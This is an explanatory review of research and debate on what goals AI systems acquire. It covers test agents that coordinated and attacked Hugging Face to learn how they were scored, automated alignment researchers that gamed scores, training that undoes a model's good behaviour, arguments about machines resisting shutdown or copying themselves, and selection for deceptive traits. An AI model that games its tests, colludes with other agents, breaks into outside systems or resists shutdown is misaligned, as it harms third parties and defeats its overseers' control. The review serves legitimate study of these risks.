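This is much better evidence about goals than a cheating rate, because the task stayed the same and only the model's beliefs changed. It doesn't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake. Someone who works hard for a good performance review may want the praise or the pay rise, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The result still counts somewhat against Alex Turner's view that an AI probably won't want reward for its own sake.

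It also doesn't show what goals released models have, because developers add safety training and more capable models sometimes recognise this kind of conflict as a test. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the style that users preferred. A model that does this might be loyal to users, or it might have inferred that the test rewarded loyalty to them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

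In July 2026, OpenAI ran thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit security flaws, and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

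Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the answers the test required. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. If their only goal had been to produce the right answers, they could have stopped on the first day. Their goal seems to have been to pass, and they acted on a false belief about how to do that, much as o3 acted on the invented documents.

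However, wanting to pass their own tasks doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help other agents. A few of these agents thought they had already ruined their own chances of passing, but others reasoned about helping their peers or keeping a commitment. One agent abandoned an experiment because it might have made the agent fail.

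Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined in, although they realised it was unethical and outside their task. Their motives were mixed, and concern for scores seems to have been the most important. At least one agent refused because it thought the activity was malicious.

Much of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them. The investigation also didn't cover earlier incidents during training, so it can't show whether training rewarded similar behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

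### When intended behaviour carries over

There is also good evidence that developers can train behaviour that carries over as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten common faults in other models, including deception, flattery, seeking power, inventing facts and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The agents proposed and tested training methods, building on one another's results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the trained model's general abilities.

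The agents tried to improve scores on three to five different tests for each fault. For each test, the researchers calculated:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test results, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall.

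All ten faults became less common. For every fault, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also behaved better in nearly all the open-ended conversations an automated auditor used to provoke them. Optimising for a single test produced no improvements that carried over, just as training with the coin in one place hadn't taught the agent to look for coins.

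In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already had some training in good behaviour, so its score was not due to the 2,400 examples alone.

These are improvements in behaviour. A model that had learned what safety testers reward would also do well, though this is a less likely explanation for the small models in the main experiments than for Opus. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, also warn that automated safety research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AIs notice.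 This is less of a problem for faults with good tests, which are the ones Chen and colleagues chose. (The automated researchers themselves cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.)

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether good behaviour lasts when later training works against it. They first taught gpt-oss-20b five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest, never cheating on a test, and preferring six cheeses that are common in America. Then they rewarded it for breaking some of the rules. It still learned to cheat on coding tasks. But on written tasks, which were unlike that training, it cheated only about half as often as the original model did when given the same rewards without being taught the rules first. It also mostly kept its preference for the cheeses.

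The rule against harm did little to prevent harmful answers when training directly rewarded them. The researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of training, the share of harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82% in the original model and had reached 60% in the models that had learned the rules. After 120 steps, the share was about the same in both.

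The later training doesn't seem to have erased the rule from these models. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was only 34%. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that good behaviour may have lasted in some earlier studies because the later training didn't reward its opposite.

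### Which account of AI motives fits best?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from Redwood Research, sets out the main theories about which goals training produces. Some researchers predict that powerful AIs will want reward itself. Others expect training to leave a collection of habits and preferences that apply in different situations. Still others think an AI could have an almost arbitrary long-term goal and might behave well in training because doing so helps it reach that goal. An AI of any of these kinds could earn high rewards in training.

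Redwood Research uses "motivation" to mean whatever pattern best predicts an AI's choices, without claiming that anything inside the AI resembles a desire. By this definition, the later version of o3 had a motivation to satisfy its grader, at least on some coding tasks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misbehaviour in current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly centred on doing well in training and tests.

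A pure desire for reward doesn't explain why gpt-oss-20b kept its taste in cheese or why some agents gave up their own chances in order to help others, so the theory that training produces many habits and preferences also fits part of the evidence. None of these experiments found an arbitrary long-term goal, but a model with a hidden one might behave just like a model whose goal was to score highly. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them.

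The agents that ran past coins or collected useless keys resemble people fairly closely, since they kept pursuing a proxy after conditions changed. The later version of o3 looks more like Yudkowsky's imaginary creature that cares only about reproduction, because its choices followed the training criterion itself. More reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency to follow the criterion, probably because a language model, unlike our ancestors, can have a concept of what is selecting it.

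The motives of current models are also much easier to change than human desires. Sixty training steps made gpt-oss-20b answer most of the disguised harmful requests, so developers could accidentally undo a model's good behaviour the next time they train it.

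## Would an artificial mind have the selfish drives of an evolved animal?

Animals fear death, fight rivals and compete for rank because ancestors that did so left more descendants. A chatbot has no such ancestors, and companies keep it if customers like it, so one might expect it to be helpful to the point of servility and indifferent to being replaced.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun took this reassuring view in 2019, as *The Selfish Machine* notes. A recent version, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), argues that organisms became selfish because they had to compete for resources, and that nothing comparable in AI training would make a machine want to enslave or exterminate people. It considers chatbots' flattery of users the greater danger.

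A machine without an animal's evolutionary history lacks one reason to have an animal's drives. But selecting a mind for usefulness doesn't guarantee that it will want to be useful, just as evolution selected people for reproductive fitness without making them want it. A machine could also come to act selfishly because survival might help it achieve its goals, because it might copy human drives from human writing, or because something like natural selection might act on AI systems.

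### Staying alive to fetch the coffee

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. On this view, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*, a brilliant machine could have no final goal except making paperclips. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. If it is right, a machine could become more intelligent without becoming kinder or more eager for power.

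*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some means are useful for almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its makers designed it carefully, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom adds that most goals are also easier to achieve with more resources, better technology and a guarantee that nobody will change the goal.

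How much a machine would gain by resisting depends on its goal. Put simply, resisting is worthwhile if:

s × V > c

- s is the chance that someone would otherwise switch the machine off before it finishes.
- V is how much of its goal would then go unachieved.
- c is what resisting would cost it, measured in the same way.

Suppose a robot has to fetch one cup of coffee, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it stops to disable its switch, there is a 5% chance that somebody will notice and give the job to something else. Disabling the switch would save 0.01 cups on average and lose 0.05, so the robot should leave it alone. Now suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over the next century. Someone will almost certainly switch it off at some point, and it would then lose most of the paperclips it could have made, so preventing this is worth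 sacrificing many paperclips. The argument that machines will resist being switched off is therefore strong for machines with long-term, open-ended goals and weak for machines with small, short tasks.

Instrumental convergence also doesn't predict a fear of death or an attachment to rank, although it does predict some of the behaviour of a selfish animal. If another machine with the same goal is ready to take over, V is close to zero and the first machine has no reason to resist being replaced. A machine might seek a good reputation because people would then trust it with more resources, but it would have no reason to envy anyone else's.

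*Instrumental succession* objects that the argument assumes either existing self-interest or a fixed goal, and that nobody has identified a clear mechanism that would produce these dispositions. Self-interest isn't necessary, since the paperclip machine's only goal is to make paperclips. But the machine does need a lasting goal, and Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, doubts that present systems have one. He argues that an evolved animal's drives apply in every context and come with a sense of self, while a program's targets are narrow and depend on context. A language model, for example, does nothing until someone prompts it.

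A commenter on his essay replied that AI agents now pursue goals for about an hour, and that this period is growing quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in because they were trying to pass a test, and they didn't need an animal's sense of self to do so.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, also points out that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program does behave much as Omohundro predicted within the game. It protects its queen and captures its opponent's pieces, although only checkmate wins. It ignores its off switch because it can only move pieces and its model of the world contains only the board, whereas an agent with access to a company's computers has many more options.

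### Drives copied from human writing

People often write about wanting to stay alive, and novelists have often written about computers that want the same. *Instrumental succession* argues that imitation of such writing explains most reports of self-preservation in AI models better than instrumental reasoning does. Boudry agrees, and cites Séb Krier of Google, who observes that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write text that fits the story, much as it will declare undying love in a romance.

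A model can still do harm through imitation, for example by copying itself to another computer because fictional AIs do so. Boudry accepts that even the mere appearance of deception can be worrying. Imitation could also give a model drives that instrumental reasoning would not, such as spite or wounded pride. But human writing also contains plenty of self-sacrifice, and later training can encourage a model to imitate that instead.

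Experiments could help to separate the two explanations. If a model is imitating stories, its attempts to survive should depend on how closely its situation resembles a story about a threatened AI. If it is reasoning that survival is a means to completing its task, the attempts should stop when survival no longer helps. A model could well do some of both.

Boudry thinks real deception requires something with an interest at stake. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no intentions, but the genes for the markings spread when the deception works. He says nothing similar happens when a chatbot misleads somebody.

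### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that something similar will happen. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy the more successful designs.

Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agents not to break the law and another telling them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to do better and their design will spread. Similarly, if one AI is easy to switch off and another is so involved in a firm's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance, the firm will probably keep the second. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean only that a system behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others. The lancet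 liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that needs no malice to make an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep will eat them both.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait without any mention of genes:

change in the average = Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many copies people make of it relative to the average, and d is how much those copies differ from the original. Cov is the covariance and E is the average. Suppose half of all agents break the law when they can get away with it (z = 1), the rest never do (z = 0), and companies make 50% more copies of the lawbreakers. Then w is 1.2 for lawbreakers and 0.8 for the others. The first term adds ten percentage points, which raises the lawbreakers' share to 60%. But if developers retrain one in six of the lawbreaking copies to obey the law, the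 second term subtracts those ten points. Whether lawbreaking spreads depends on which effect is larger, which the equation alone doesn't determine.

Hendrycks argues that if some developers build considerate AIs, others will build less considerate ones, and competition will select for the less considerate. He thinks competition has already made developers less careful. For example, engineers could read the rules inside Deep Blue, but they gave up that transparency for the better performance of neural networks. He also expects AIs to evolve very fast, with perhaps millions of generations in one human lifetime. That would require AIs to copy and modify themselves, since developers now spend months training a leading model.

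### Dogs and feral software

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness, and they often kill a dog that attacks people or stop it from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to cover breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness follows only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

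Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial competition need not reward dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security and led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But a user may never notice that an AI has misled them, whereas a plane crash is obvious to everyone. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can fail in many more ways than a nuclear reactor, and that its inner workings are obscure. They reply that farmers also bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes, though this breeding did produce some poisonous potatoes.

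They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army could breed AI to kill. In that case, though, the danger would come from what the breeder wants.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. As Boudry reports, they object that farmers mostly selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which didn't make the animals harder to manage. Developers are selecting AI for intelligence, which is what lets people control animals.

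Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that breeding can go wrong even if people keep control, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests can miss rare disasters. For example, a system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses has a 99% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If it were used ten million times a day, it would fail about a hundred times a day.

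Boudry and Müller's group agree that AI would be dangerous if it went feral, meaning that it reproduced without human control, and both want to prevent this. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. Attempts to wipe out such systems could make matters worse by selecting for those best at escaping, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he concedes that humans wiped out several large mammals. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when a system becomes able to evolve.

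Hendrycks would be right if AIs, or the companies that run them, copied whatever spread best, and if disregard for people helped an AI to spread. Boudry and Friederich would be right if people kept deciding which systems to copy, could recognise dangerous traits, and were willing to reject profitable systems that had them. People make these decisions now, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that they will continue to at first, as AIs take over more of the work of designing their successors, because people will still allocate the computing power.

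Even selection without human control might favour AIs that help people, if those AIs depended on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this case. Helping people slows an AI lineage's immediate growth but makes people better able to support the lineage later. In an invented example where good and bad years alternate, a lineage that ignores people grows by 80% in good years and shrinks by 50% in bad ones, so it loses 10% every two years. A lineage that helps people grows by only 30% in good years but shrinks by only 10% in bad ones, so it gains 17% every two years. In the paper's model, selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, but it favours no help at all if the help is too poorly targeted.

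### Breeding models with an imperfect test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens when people control the breeding but their tests are imperfect. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it makes the model look on a test and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it makes the model look good but does harm, although nothing in the simulation tries to deceive anyone. In each generation, models with higher test scores are more likely to leave copies.

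The quality of the test depends on the correlation ρ between the two numbers. In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection starts is:

share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25% for a useless test (ρ = 0), about 10% for a good one (ρ = 0.8) and 0% for a perfect one (ρ = 1). With the useless test, selection raised the average share to about 35%. Even with the good test, some deceptive beliefs spread to every model in the population. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed the result.

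Eicher then drew the beliefs from three groups, one mostly beneficial, one mostly neutral and one mostly deceptive. When the deceptive group supplied only 10% of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs still made up 32% at the end. The true rise is probably smaller than from 10% to 32%, because some beliefs in the neutral group must also have looked good and done harm. Selection was also unlikely to remove the deceptive group, since its beliefs looked exactly as good on average as the beneficial ones.

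Random mutations gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, mutations raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models did slightly more harm than under weak selection.

Eicher compared several remedies with a basic version of the simulation:

- Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs made the models' average effect on the world worse.
- Gradually improving the evaluators' ability to tell good beliefs from harmful ones cut the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Eicher regards this as economically costly.
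- Combining both changes with mutation cut the share by about 9 points and improved the models' effect on the world, while test scores stayed about the same.

Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three were necessary. Real models also don't consist of independent beliefs with fixed values, and people would probably withdraw a model that did something terrible. Still, the simulation illustrates how domestication can fail without anyone losing control of reproduction. The harmful beliefs spread because the test didn't distinguish them from good ones, and they had nothing to do with survival or power, so the simulation doesn't support Hendrycks's more specific prediction.

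### Selection outside the code

Some writers on AI risk argue that evolution will act on AI whether or not anyone chooses it as a design method. Programmers sometimes dismiss it as a search algorithm too slow to use for designing AI. But anything whose effects lead to more copies of it will become more common, and for AI this includes chips, data centres and power supplies as well as software. If one design of data centre makes more money than others, companies will build more like it, whatever its software is for. Even a single AI that ran everything would consist of many parts, and some would last longer or spread faster than others. On this argument, the whole system would gradually come to suit machinery, which doesn't need food or breathable air.

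Nobody can abolish selection in this sense, but its effect depends on how much inherited variation there is. A computer can compare every copy of a program with the original and discard any that differ, which stops random errors from building up. This check doesn't apply to changes that an AI makes deliberately when it designs a successor. Boudry and Friederich expect a superintelligent AI to plan such changes instead of leaving them to blind selection.

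Foresight may not be enough to keep companies from adopting risky designs when they have competitors. A company can know that a design is risky and still use it because it expects to lose business to a rival that does. Selection through the economy therefore seems a more immediate concern than selection among chips and power stations, which for now spread only when people build more of them.
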